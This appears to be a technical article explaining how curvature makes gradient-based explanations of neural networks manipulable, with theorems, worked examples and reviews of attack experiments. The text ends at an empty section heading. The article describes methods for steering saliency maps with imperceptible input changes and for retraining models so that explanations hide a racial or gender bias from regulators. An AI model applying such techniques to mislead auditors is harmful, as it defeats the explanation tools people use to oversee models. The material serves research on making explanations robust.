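# Curvature as a Shared Cause of Manipulable Gradient Explanations

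## Gradient explanations and what it means to manipulate them

Gradient explanations are a family of methods for estimating why a neural network produced a particular output. A neural network is a function with a very large number of parameters, which training adjusts until the function fits a collection of examples. A medical image classifier, for example, takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class, such as "malignant" and "benign". A doctor can't tell from the parameters why the classifier gave those scores. Attributions help by scoring how much each input feature, internal component or training example contributed to the output. Gradient methods calculate these attributions from derivatives, which takes little compute because training already relies on them.

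Since 2017, researchers have shown that people can manipulate such scores. An invisible change to an image, or a little extra training of the model, can drastically alter the explanation while the prediction stays the same. According to one well-known account, this happens because the network's function is highly curved, so its gradient can change direction even where its value does not change. The account was first developed for attributions to pixels, and it is much less clear whether it also covers attributions to neurons and to training examples.

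### Gradients, level sets and Hessians

The decision function $g(x)$ gives the score (or probability) of the predicted class at input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. Its gradient $\nabla g(x)$ is the list of $d$ partial derivatives, and entry $i$ is the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ alone changes slightly. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has about 150,000 entries.

A level set is the set of all inputs that give the same output, much as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. The gradient is perpendicular to the level set, since the gradient points straight uphill and a small step along the contour doesn't change the height.

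The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the rate at which gradient entry $i$ changes as $x_j$ changes, so for a small step $\delta$

$$\nabla g(x+\delta) - \nabla g(x) \approx H\delta.$$

A linear function $g(x) = w^\top x + b$ has a Hessian of zero and the same gradient, $w$, everywhere. Changing the input can therefore alter a gradient explanation only if the model is non-linear, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) point out in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*.

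Moving an input along a level set can change its gradient explanation without changing the output. Let $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, whose level sets are circles. At $(1, 0)$ the gradient is $(2, 0)$, which gives all the credit to $x_1$. At $(0, 1)$ it is $(0, 2)$, which gives all the credit to $x_2$. The output is 1 at both points and everywhere on the circular arc between them. The level-set curvature is the rate at which the gradient's direction turns along a level set (its extreme values by direction are the principal curvatures), and for a circle of radius $r$ it equals $1/r$. Shifting all the credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$ requires moving a distance of about 1.57 along the circle of radius 1, but only 0.016 along a circle of radius 0.01.

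A network has derivatives with respect to its parameters and its activations (the values its internal units pass on) as well as its input, so "the Hessian" needs a qualifier. The input Hessian and the parameter Hessian are different matrices. There are also mixed derivatives, taken once with respect to each of two kinds of variable, such as input and parameters.

### Three kinds of attribution

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that separate research communities developed attribution to features, training data and components, each with its own vocabulary, although all three kinds of attribution use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. Only the gradient-based methods are relevant here.

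**Input features.** A pathologist wants to know which part of a slide led a classifier to answer "malignant". The simplest tool is the saliency map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which scores pixel $i$ by

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(x)\right|.$$

Gradient explanations extend an idea from linear models. If the score for an image $x$ were $w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the score at that image.

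Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value, $x_i \, \partial g/\partial x_i$. For a linear model this is exactly what the feature adds to the score. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

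$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g(\bar{x} + t(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

These scores add up to $g(x) - g(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. The extra computation is useful because a function can go flat. For example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is a standard building block of networks, rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays constant. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain saliency score is zero, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $x$ a score of 1.

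**Internal components.** An engineer who wants a translation system to run faster needs to know which parts the system can do without. Translation models of the transformer type contain many attention heads, units that work in parallel and combine information from different positions in a text. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, scored head $h$ by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|,$$

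where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over data. It is gradient times input again, with an activation in place of the input. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could take out 20% of the heads in an English-to-French model, and 40% in the language model BERT, before performance noticeably suffered. A relative of this score, attribution patching, multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's activations on two inputs.

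**Training examples.** A lender whose model marks an applicant as a credit risk might ask which past borrowers in the training records pushed it to that answer. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect of giving a training example $z$ slightly more weight on the loss at a test example $z_{\text{test}}$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,u_{\text{test}}^\top H_\theta^{-1} u_z.$$

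Here $u_z = \nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ at the training example $z$ with respect to the parameters $\theta$, taken at their trained values. $u_{\text{test}}$ is the same gradient at the test example, and $H_\theta$ is the parameter Hessian of the average training loss. A negative value means more weight on $z$ would lower the test loss.

So each formula contains a first derivative of the same trained network with respect to the input, the activations or the parameters. The influence function also contains an inverse Hessian, but that matrix is computed from the training set, so a change to the test input affects the score only through $u_{\text{test}}$.

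### Manipulation with the output "unchanged"

Input manipulation makes a small change to the input while the model stays fixed. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions for a manipulated image: the network's output stays approximately constant, the explanation is close to a target map chosen in advance, and the perturbation is too small to notice.

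In model manipulation, someone alters the weights and leaves the inputs alone. This can produce false explanations for every input, whereas altering an image affects only that image's explanation. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. The developer keeps the bias but retrains the model until the explanations no longer reveal it to a regulator. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, similarly describe a bank that decides loans mainly by gender and shows explanations based only on finances.

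Training-data manipulation changes the examples the model learns from. Koh and Liang computed changes to training images, invisible to the eye, that flip a network's predictions on test images. This is evidence that a model can be manipulated through its training data, but because they targeted predictions, it doesn't show that anyone has manipulated attributions this way.

Changing an explanation is easy if the output may change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced trained weights with random ones and saw gradient maps change, as they should, because the network had lost what it had learned. Manipulation requires the output to stay the same, and studies differ on what that means. The strictest version refers to the data manifold, the lower-dimensional set on or near which real inputs lie. (Most possible arrangements of pixels look like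 static, and photographs occupy a thin slice of the space.)

| Study | What changes | What stays the same | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | one input | the predicted label | the class score, though confidence did not change significantly in their experiments |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | one input | the label and, very nearly, all class probabilities | the probabilities, by a median of about $10^{-3}$ |
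| Heo and colleagues | the weights | accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection, to within about 2% | predictions on individual images |
| Anders and colleagues | the weights | in theory, every output on the data manifold | outputs away from the manifold |

These differences matter for any argument about level sets. Only the condition that Dombrowski and colleagues impose keeps the input close to its original level set. If only the label must stay the same, the score can change, and some of the change in the gradient may come from that rather than from movement along a level set. In the studies that alter weights, the input stays fixed and the function changes.

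### Measuring how far an explanation has moved

Four measures recur in this literature. The Pearson correlation compares two sets of scores $a$ and $b$ entry by entry:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation between two sets of scores is 1 when one set is the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, and near 0 when they have no linear relation. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring items that two attributions have in common; Ghorbani and colleagues used $k = 1000$ for pixels in large photographs and $k = 5$ for training images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps patch by patch,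 and equals 1 for identical maps.

The measures can disagree. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network from its top layer down, integrated-gradients maps still resembled the originals in rank correlation when compared by absolute value. With the signs kept, the correlation dropped to zero almost at once. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise of at most 8 intensity steps per pixel reduced top-$k$ overlap to less than 30% on average, with $k = 1000$, but did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. They found that how far a map's centre of mass moved matched the visible change better.

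*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that uncorrelated noise is enough to push SSIM to its minimum, so a low SSIM between two maps may mean only that they are noisy. A high SSIM between a manipulated map and its chosen target is safer evidence, because noise does not produce high SSIM.

Explanations also differ when nobody manipulates them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An attack that lowers the rank correlation to 0.5 therefore changes the explanation no more than switching methods typically does.

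### An accurate score can be easy to steer

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a saliency map can be manipulated without being wrong, because it correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both the original input and the altered one. In the circle example, both gradients are exact.

Approximation error is the gap between a gradient-based score and the effect it estimates, such as the effect of actually removing a feature, neuron or training example. It is separate from manipulability, and the flat function above has the first without the second. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero even though $x$ produced the whole output, and it stays zero for any change to $x$ smaller than 1.

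Much of the evidence people cite for the reliability of gradient scores concerns approximation error. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, found a correlation of 0.92 between gradient times activation and the drop in class score when they removed filters (groups of neurons) from an image network. They add that removing filters one at a time is close to taking a gradient, which inflates the correlation. Koh and Liang found that influence functions closely matched real retraining for a simple digit classifier with one example removed. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, say the estimate can be inaccurate for groups of examples, since removing many at once can change the parameters a lot. None of these tests involved an adversary, and a tiny perturbation could still rearrange scores that showed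 a correlation of 0.92 on ordinary images.

Both faults depend on the Hessian $H$. Over a step $\delta$, a linear estimate is off by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, and the gradient changes by $H\delta$. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), which builds on the same kind of head score as Michel and colleagues, bounds the damage from removing heads by a first-order term plus a quadratic term that involves the loss's second derivative. A large Hessian can therefore make a score both inaccurate over long steps and unstable over short ones, but showing each effect requires different experiments.

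### A strong and a weak form of the claim

Dombrowski and colleagues call the large curvature of the decision function "one important culprit". Their theorem covers only the gradient of the output with respect to the input, but there are two ways to extend the idea to neurons and training examples.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that the curvature of a network's decision function with respect to its input explains why saliency maps, component attributions and data attributions can all be manipulated. If so, this curvature predicts how easily someone can manipulate each of them, and smoothing the function in the input should protect all three.

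The weak form of the claim is that some second derivative of the network explains each case, but it may differ between cases. When the input moves by $\delta$, a saliency gradient changes by the input Hessian times $\delta$. Ghorbani and colleagues show that the part of an influence function that depends on the test input changes by a mixed derivative in input and parameters, $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$, times $\delta$. For a component attribution, the gradient changes through a mixed derivative in input and activations. These matrices all belong to one network, but their definitions don't imply that when one is large, the others are too.

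The weak form is much easier to defend because it is true almost by definition. Each of these scores contains a first derivative, so a small, smooth change that shifts that derivative involves some second derivative. The claim is informative only once someone measures the size of the relevant second derivative and checks whether reducing it makes the scores harder to manipulate.

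## How a gradient can turn while the output stays fixed

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a theorem that extends the picture of a gradient turning around a tight circle to networks with any number of inputs. The theorem limits how far a saliency map can change as the input moves along a level set, and the limit is proportional to the curvature. Low curvature therefore guarantees stable maps. The theorem does not prove the separate claim that high curvature makes maps manipulable, which is false in general.

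### From the Hessian to the turning rate

Multiplying a saliency map by 10 doesn't change which pixels matter most, so Dombrowski and colleagues rescale the gradient to length 1:

$$n(x) = \frac{\nabla g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|}.$$

The vector $n$ is perpendicular to $S$, the level set through the input, at every point. The tangent space consists of the directions in which the input can move very slightly without leaving $S$. If the input has $d$ dimensions, the tangent space has $d-1$, because it lacks only the gradient direction.

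The Weingarten map takes a tangent direction $u$ and returns $-D_u n$, where $D_u n$ is the rate at which $n$ changes as the input moves in direction $u$. The minus sign is a convention that affects only the sign of the curvatures below. The result is also a tangent vector, because $n$ always has length 1 and so its rate of change is perpendicular to $n$.

A step in direction $u$ changes $\nabla g$ at the rate $Hu$, where $H$ is the input Hessian. Part of $Hu$ may point along the gradient. That part makes the gradient longer or shorter, and the rescaling cancels it. What remains is

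$$D_u n = \frac{1}{\|\nabla g\|}\,P H u, \qquad P = I - n n^\top,$$

where $P$ deletes any component along the gradient. The matrix $PHP/\|\nabla g\|$ is symmetric, so the tangent space has $d-1$ perpendicular directions $e_i$ that the matrix merely stretches, each by a factor $\lambda_i$. These are the principal directions and the principal curvatures. A short step of length $s$ along $e_i$ changes $n$ by $\lambda_i s\, e_i$. In other words, adding a faint pattern $e_i$ to the image adds a multiple of the same pattern to the normalised map.

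For $g = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the Hessian is $2I$ and the gradient has length $2r$ at distance $r$ from the origin, so the formula gives $1/r$, the correct curvature for a circle of radius $r$. The Hessian is the same everywhere, but the curvature rises from 1 at $r = 1$ to 100 at $r = 0.01$ because the gradient is shorter near the origin, and the same sideways change rotates a short vector more than a long one.

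Published formulas for this quantity vary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared several in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They found that one omits the division by the gradient's length, and another builds $P$ from the gradient without first rescaling it to length 1. Curvature values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### A ceiling on the change

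The theorem adds up this turning along a path. Let $p$ and $p_0$ be two inputs on the same level set, and let $d_g(p, p_0)$ be their geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the level set. Theorem 1 of Dombrowski and colleagues assumes that:

- the network uses softplus activations, a smooth substitute for ReLU with a sharpness parameter $\beta$;
- the part of the level set within some radius of $p$ is connected, and contains $p_0$;
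- the gradient's length is at least $c > 0$ everywhere on that part.

Then

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d_g(p,p_0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere on that part of the level set.

The left-hand inequality follows from splitting the shortest path into tiny steps. A step of length $ds$ can change $n$ by at most $|\lambda_{\max}|\,ds$, so the whole path can change $n$ by at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ times the path's length. The right-hand inequality comes from differentiating the network twice, layer by layer. Every term of the Hessian contains one second derivative of softplus, which is proportional to $\beta$, and otherwise only weights and first derivatives of at most 1. The Hessian's size is therefore at most $\beta\tilde C$, where $\tilde C$ depends on the weights. Dividing by the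 smallest possible gradient length, $c$, gives $C = \tilde C/c$.

If $g$ is a class probability that has levelled off near 1, its gradient almost vanishes, so the constant $c$ is tiny and the upper bound is very large. A small perturbation also doesn't ensure a small $d_g$, because two images with nearly identical pixels can be far apart along a folded level set.

The theorem applies to the plain gradient. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives a similar bound for integrated gradients in a one-layer model. The bound has a curvature term and a term that depends on the slope of the activation function. The slope term is expected because integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - \bar x_i$, so its scores shift a little with the input even when the model is linear.

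### Softplus and the kinks of ReLU networks

Most of the image networks in the attack experiments use ReLU, which Theorem 1 excludes. The slope of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at $z = 0$, where it doesn't exist. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and its Hessian is zero inside each piece. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that the curvature of such a network's decision boundary is, strictly, either zero or undefined at every point. Someone who computed the Hessian at an image would get zero and might wrongly conclude that the saliency map there was safe from manipulation.

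Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, work through a network with two ReLU units:

$$g(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

At the top of the level line $g = 0.01$, only the left-hand unit is active, and the gradient is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which credits both inputs equally. Further down, where the line crosses $x_1 = x_2$, the other unit switches on and the gradient jumps to $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which gives all the credit to $x_1$. Where the line then crosses $x_1 = -x_2$, the left-hand unit switches off and the gradient becomes $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The gradient turns 45 degrees at each kink, for a total of 90 degrees, and the kinks are only 0.014 apart.

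Softplus rounds off these corners:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right).$$

The slope of softplus climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, and its second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$ when $z = 0$. The slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over about 4.4 units of $z$ at $\beta = 1$, and over only 0.044 at $\beta = 100$. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the ceiling $\beta C d_g$ rises without limit. The change in the gradient stays bounded because each unit's slope still only goes from 0 to 1, but it happens over a shorter distance.

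To cover ReLU itself, the 2020 paper treats the second derivative as a spike of zero width and area 1. A spike has no useful value at a point, but its integral along a path is well defined. For a path on which the output stays constant and which crosses $K$ kinks, the resulting bound is

$$\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla g(x_{\text{adv}})\|^2 \le K \prod_{l} \|W^{(l)}\|_F^2,$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the manipulated input, $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights of layer $l$, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This bound runs out quickly. The gradient of such a network can never be longer than the product of the weight norms, so two gradients can never differ by more than twice that product. Squaring gives a factor of 4, and from four kinks onwards the bound adds nothing to what was already certain.

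The value of $\beta$ alone doesn't determine how curved a softplus network is. Because $\mathrm{softplus}_{10}(z) = 0.1\,\mathrm{softplus}_1(10z)$, replacing $\beta = 10$ with $\beta = 1$ and rescaling the weights and biases to match gives exactly the same function, with the same level sets. A conference reviewer of Dombrowski and colleagues similarly objected that a softplus network trained from the start isn't guaranteed to have a smaller Hessian bound than a ReLU network. In response, the 2020 paper reports that networks trained with different values of $\beta$ ended up with similar weight norms, so in practice training did not undo the smoothing.

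### Letting the output change a little

Theorem 1 requires both inputs to lie on exactly the same level set, and real attacks only come close to that. The 2020 paper drops the requirement. Take any path $\gamma$ from $x$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$. The change in the gradient is the integral of the Hessian along the path, so if the Frobenius norm of the Hessian never exceeds $H^*$,

$$\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla g(x_{\text{adv}})\| \le H^* L(\gamma),$$

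where $L(\gamma)$ is the length of the path. The path no longer has to follow a level set, so one can choose the straight line, and the bound becomes $H^*$ times the size of the perturbation. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) had already derived the same inequality for all perturbations up to a given radius.

This version is easier to apply, but it measures the unnormalised gradient. Multiplying $g$ by 10 makes both sides of the inequality ten times larger without changing the level sets or the normalised map. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) removes this dependence on scale by bounding the relative change in the gradient. If the function is locally quadratic, the relative change is at most a normalised curvature times the distance moved.

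The value of $H^*$ is usually unknown. For a fully connected softplus network with $L$ layers, let $\nu_l$ be the Frobenius norm of the weights of layer $l$. The 2020 paper proves a bound that simplifies to

$$\|H\|_F \le \frac{\beta}{4}\,(\nu_1\nu_2\cdots\nu_L)\,\bigl(\nu_1 + \nu_1\nu_2 + \dots + \nu_1\nu_2\cdots\nu_L\bigr).$$

If a network has six layers, each with a weight norm of 5, and $\beta = 10$, the last term of the sum alone contributes $2.5 \times 5^{12}$, or about 600 million. Dombrowski and colleagues report a Hessian norm of about 504 for a six-layer network for small photographs, also with $\beta = 10$ and with no measures to reduce curvature. That network is convolutional, so the comparison is only rough, but the two numbers differ by a factor of about a million. Ghorbani and colleagues, who derive a bound of the same type from the weights, acknowledge that such bounds are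 "rarely tight". The formula is useful for identifying what would lower the Hessian norm, but it is a poor estimate of the norm's size.

### A ripple too small to see in the output

A function of two inputs shows how the pieces fit together:

$$g(x,y) = x + 0.01\sin(500y).$$

The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.01, so a plot of $g$ would look like a flat ramp. But the gradient is $(1,\ 5\cos 500y)$, and its second entry swings between $-5$ and $5$.

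As the input moves along the level set from $500y = \pi/2$ to $500y = \pi$, the ripple falls from 0.01 to 0 and $x$ rises by 0.01, so the output stays fixed. The two endpoints are about 0.0105 apart in a straight line, or 0.0107 along the level set. The gradient turns 79 degrees between them, from $(1,0)$ to $(1,-5)$. At the start only $x$ has a nonzero score, and at the end the score of $y$ is five times as large as that of $x$ in magnitude.

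The only nonzero entry of the Hessian is $-2500\sin 500y$. At the start, the gradient has length 1 and the level set runs in the $y$ direction, so the level set's curvature is 2,500, the same as a circle of radius 0.0004. At the end, the Hessian and the curvature are both zero. Theorem 1 applies the peak curvature to the whole path, so its upper bound on the change in the unit gradient is $2500 \times 0.0107$, or about 27. The actual change is 1.27, and two unit vectors can never differ by more than 2. The 2020 bound can use the straight-line distance between the endpoints, which gives an upper bound of about 26 on the change in the full gradient. The actual change is 5.

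Both bounds are correct, but Theorem 1's is too loose to be useful here. It drops below 2 only for moves shorter than 0.0008, and it doesn't account for turns that cancel. If the input continues along the level set until the ripple completes a full cycle, the path is 0.043 long and the bound is 107, but the gradient is back at $(1,0)$.

The example also suggests why a network that predicts well might have unstable gradients. A ripple $a\sin(\omega y)$ changes the output by at most $a$, the gradient by up to $a\omega$ and the second derivative by up to $a\omega^2$. Ordinary training penalises errors in the output, which keeps $a$ small but does not directly limit $\omega$.

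### High curvature is necessary but not enough

Theorem 1 gives a useful guarantee. If no principal curvature exceeds 1 and an attacker can move the input by at most 0.1 along the level set, the unit normal changes by at most 0.1, or about 6 degrees.

A successful attack also implies a minimum curvature. In the ripple example, $n$ changed by 1.27 over a distance of 0.0107, so the curvature must reach at least $1.27/0.0107 \approx 119$ somewhere on the path. In the same way, any manipulation of a smooth network that holds the output fixed implies high curvature relative to the distance moved. This is a sound reason to attribute the manipulation to geometry, but it is close to the weak form of the claim, which is true almost by definition.

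The converse fails, because high curvature does not always turn the gradient far. Take a finer ripple, $g = x + 10^{-5}\sin(10^4 y)$. The curvature peaks at 1,000, but the second entry of the gradient stays between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, so the gradient never tilts more than 6 degrees from the $x$ direction. The tilt stays small because the curvature changes sign before the gradient can turn further. A large $|\lambda_{\max}|$ does guarantee that the gradient starts to turn quickly in at least one direction, but how far it turns depends on the distance over which the curvature persists.

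Producing a map of the attacker's choice is harder still. Suppose that the attacker wants to change $n$ by $t = \sum_i t_i e_i$. For small steps, moving by $u_i$ along $e_i$ contributes $\lambda_i u_i$, so the attacker needs

$$u_i = \frac{t_i}{\lambda_i}$$

in every direction that the target involves. To add a component of 0.5 along a direction with curvature 100, a step of 0.005 is enough. With a curvature of 1 the step has to be 0.5, and with a curvature of 0 no small step will do. The weakest curvatures that the target needs therefore decide whether it is within reach, and $\lambda_{\max}$ carries no information about them.

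Measurements suggest that strong curvature is confined to a few directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, studied two networks that classify small photographs of 3,072 input values each. When they measured curvature near 1,000 images, the large majority of principal curvatures were approximately zero. The strongly curved directions were largely the same from one image to the next and looked like small patches of stripes. Consistent with this, *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) found that only a subset of the principal curvatures grows exponentially with depth in theoretical models of networks with random weights. Paiton and colleagues studied networks with smooth activations and measured notably larger curvature in directions leading to the nearest class boundaries than in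 random directions.

Dombrowski and colleagues closely reproduced maps they had chosen, and Sarpong and Commey list arbitrary manipulation as well documented. The evidence that manipulation can be arbitrary comes from those experiments, since an upper bound can't show it. But if saliency maps depended on the same few directions, one small step could add stripes to a map but not, say, the outline of a cat. There are several ways to reconcile the two findings. The curvature measurements concern decision boundaries, where two classes tie, and the level set through the image itself may have a different shape. An attack also takes many steps, and the principal directions can change along the way. Mild curvature in thousands of directions might also be enough. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring the principal curvatures along the path of a targeted attack, which none of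 these papers did.

The same reviewer asked how the theory could be used to compare two trained models. The theory alone can't rank them. If the ceiling is 27 for one network and 270 for another, both are far above 2, so either network could have the more stable maps.

### A large Hessian with flat level sets

Ghorbani and colleagues offer another explanation for fragile saliency maps: images have a great many pixels. They start from the simplest non-linear model, $S = q(w\cdot x)$, a weighted sum followed by a non-linear function $q$. Its gradient is $q'(w\cdot x)\,w$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes feature $i$'s score, relative to its original size, by

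$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} \approx \frac{q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)}\; w\cdot\delta.$$

Shifting every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign gives $w\cdot\delta = \epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has length 1 and its $d$ entries are equally large, this sum is $\sqrt d$, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so even a tiny $\epsilon$ can have a large effect.

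The algebra is right, but the right-hand side doesn't depend on $i$. Every feature's score changes by the same factor, so the map keeps its shape. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by the sum of its scores, which turns this map into $|w_i|/\|w\|_1$ at every input. As long as $q'$ isn't zero, no perturbation can alter it. They acknowledge that in this model the direction that most affects the explanation is also the one that most affects the prediction. If the output has to stay fixed, $w\cdot\delta$ must be zero, and then the gradient doesn't change.

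The graph of $q(w\cdot x)$ is curved, but its level sets are flat. The Hessian, $q''\,w w^\top$, can be arbitrarily large, but it acts only along the gradient, so the projection $P$ removes it. Paiton and colleagues draw the same distinction between the curvature of a function's graph and that of its level sets.

| Function | Input Hessian | Level-set curvature | Normalised gradient along a level set |
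|---|---|---|---|
| $w\cdot x + b$ | zero | zero | constant |
| $q(w\cdot x)$ | $q''\,ww^\top$, any size | zero | constant |
| $x_1^2+x_2^2$ | $2I$ everywhere | $1/r$ | turns through a full circle |
| $x+0.01\sin 500y$ | up to 2,500 | up to 2,500 | swings up to 79° to either side |
| the two ReLU units | zero off the kinks | zero off the kinks | turns 45° at each kink |

Researchers often use the Hessian anyway. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, call it a direct measure of how robust an attribution is. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* reports "principal curvatures" but skips the projection to save computation, so its method would assign curvature to $q(w\cdot x)$, whose level sets are flat. A large Hessian is compatible with perfectly flat level sets, but a small Hessian and a gradient of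 reasonable length do ensure gently curved ones, because no principal curvature can exceed the Hessian's size divided by the gradient's length.

Adding a second unit can repair the dimension argument. Ghorbani and colleagues show that in a two-layer network the direction that changes the gradient most is generally not the direction that changes the score most, which makes it possible to change the map while keeping the output fixed. For example, let $S = q(w_1\cdot x) + q(w_2\cdot x)$, where $q$ is softplus with $\beta = 1$. Every entry of $w_1$ is $1/\sqrt d$, and $w_2$ is the same except that the second half of its entries are negative. When both weighted sums are 0, the gradient is proportional to $w_1 + w_2$, which gives all the credit to the first half of the pixels. Raising $w_1\cdot x$ to 1.07 and lowering $w_2\cdot x$ to $-4$ leaves the output unchanged but gives the two halves almost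 equal credit.

In an image with 150,528 input values, that takes a shift of at most 3.3 intensity steps out of 255 per value. With only two input values, the shift would have to be more than three times the whole intensity range. The curvature is the same in both cases, because $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1 for any number of input values $d$. But $d$ does affect the distance, which is the other factor in Theorem 1. Changing every value by $\epsilon$ moves the input by $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so an image with more values can be moved further along its level set before the change is noticeable.

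## Steering saliency maps by small changes to the input

The evidence that people can steer saliency maps comes from experiments on image classifiers. Ghorbani and colleagues scrambled saliency maps and moved their focus without changing the predicted label. Dombrowski and colleagues went further and reproduced maps they had chosen in advance, while all class probabilities stayed nearly constant.

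### Scrambling a map or moving its focus

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, on 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and traces the differences back to the pixels. They limited how much each pixel could change, and designed three attacks:

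- the top-$k$ attack lowers the share of the total score that belongs to the $k$ pixels with the highest original scores;
- the mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible;
- the targeted attack concentrates the scores in a region chosen in advance.

Each attack takes 300 steps, and each step slightly raises or lowers every pixel's value, whichever changes the map more in the desired way. The steps do not constrain the model's output, but the algorithm considers only images that still get the original label and returns the one whose map has changed most.

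For comparison, with random noise of 8 intensity steps per pixel, the top 1,000 pixels of the maps before and after the noise overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three explanation methods. Two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 image would overlap by about 2%, so the maps still had a lot in common.

The optimised attacks were far more effective than random noise. The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks lowered the overlap and the rank correlation by similar amounts, but the mass-centre attack changed the maps' appearance more. In one targeted attack, SqueezeNet still labelled a photograph "trailer truck" while the highest scores moved to a cloud above the truck. Random noise can reorder individual pixels, but moving a map's focus to another object took a carefully chosen perturbation.

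Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, and its formula may explain why. The method averages gradients along the line from a baseline to the image. If the image moves by $\delta$, a point a fraction $t$ of the way along this line moves by only $t\delta$. If the Hessian $H$ were the same everywhere on the line, the averaged gradient would change by $\tfrac12 H\delta$, half as much as the plain gradient. If the Hessian varies along the line, some of the changes may also cancel.

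Maps for the smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to change than those for ImageNet. Ghorbani and colleagues see this as support for their argument that high-dimensional inputs make maps fragile. However, they used a different network for CIFAR-10, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

### The directions that change the map and the prediction

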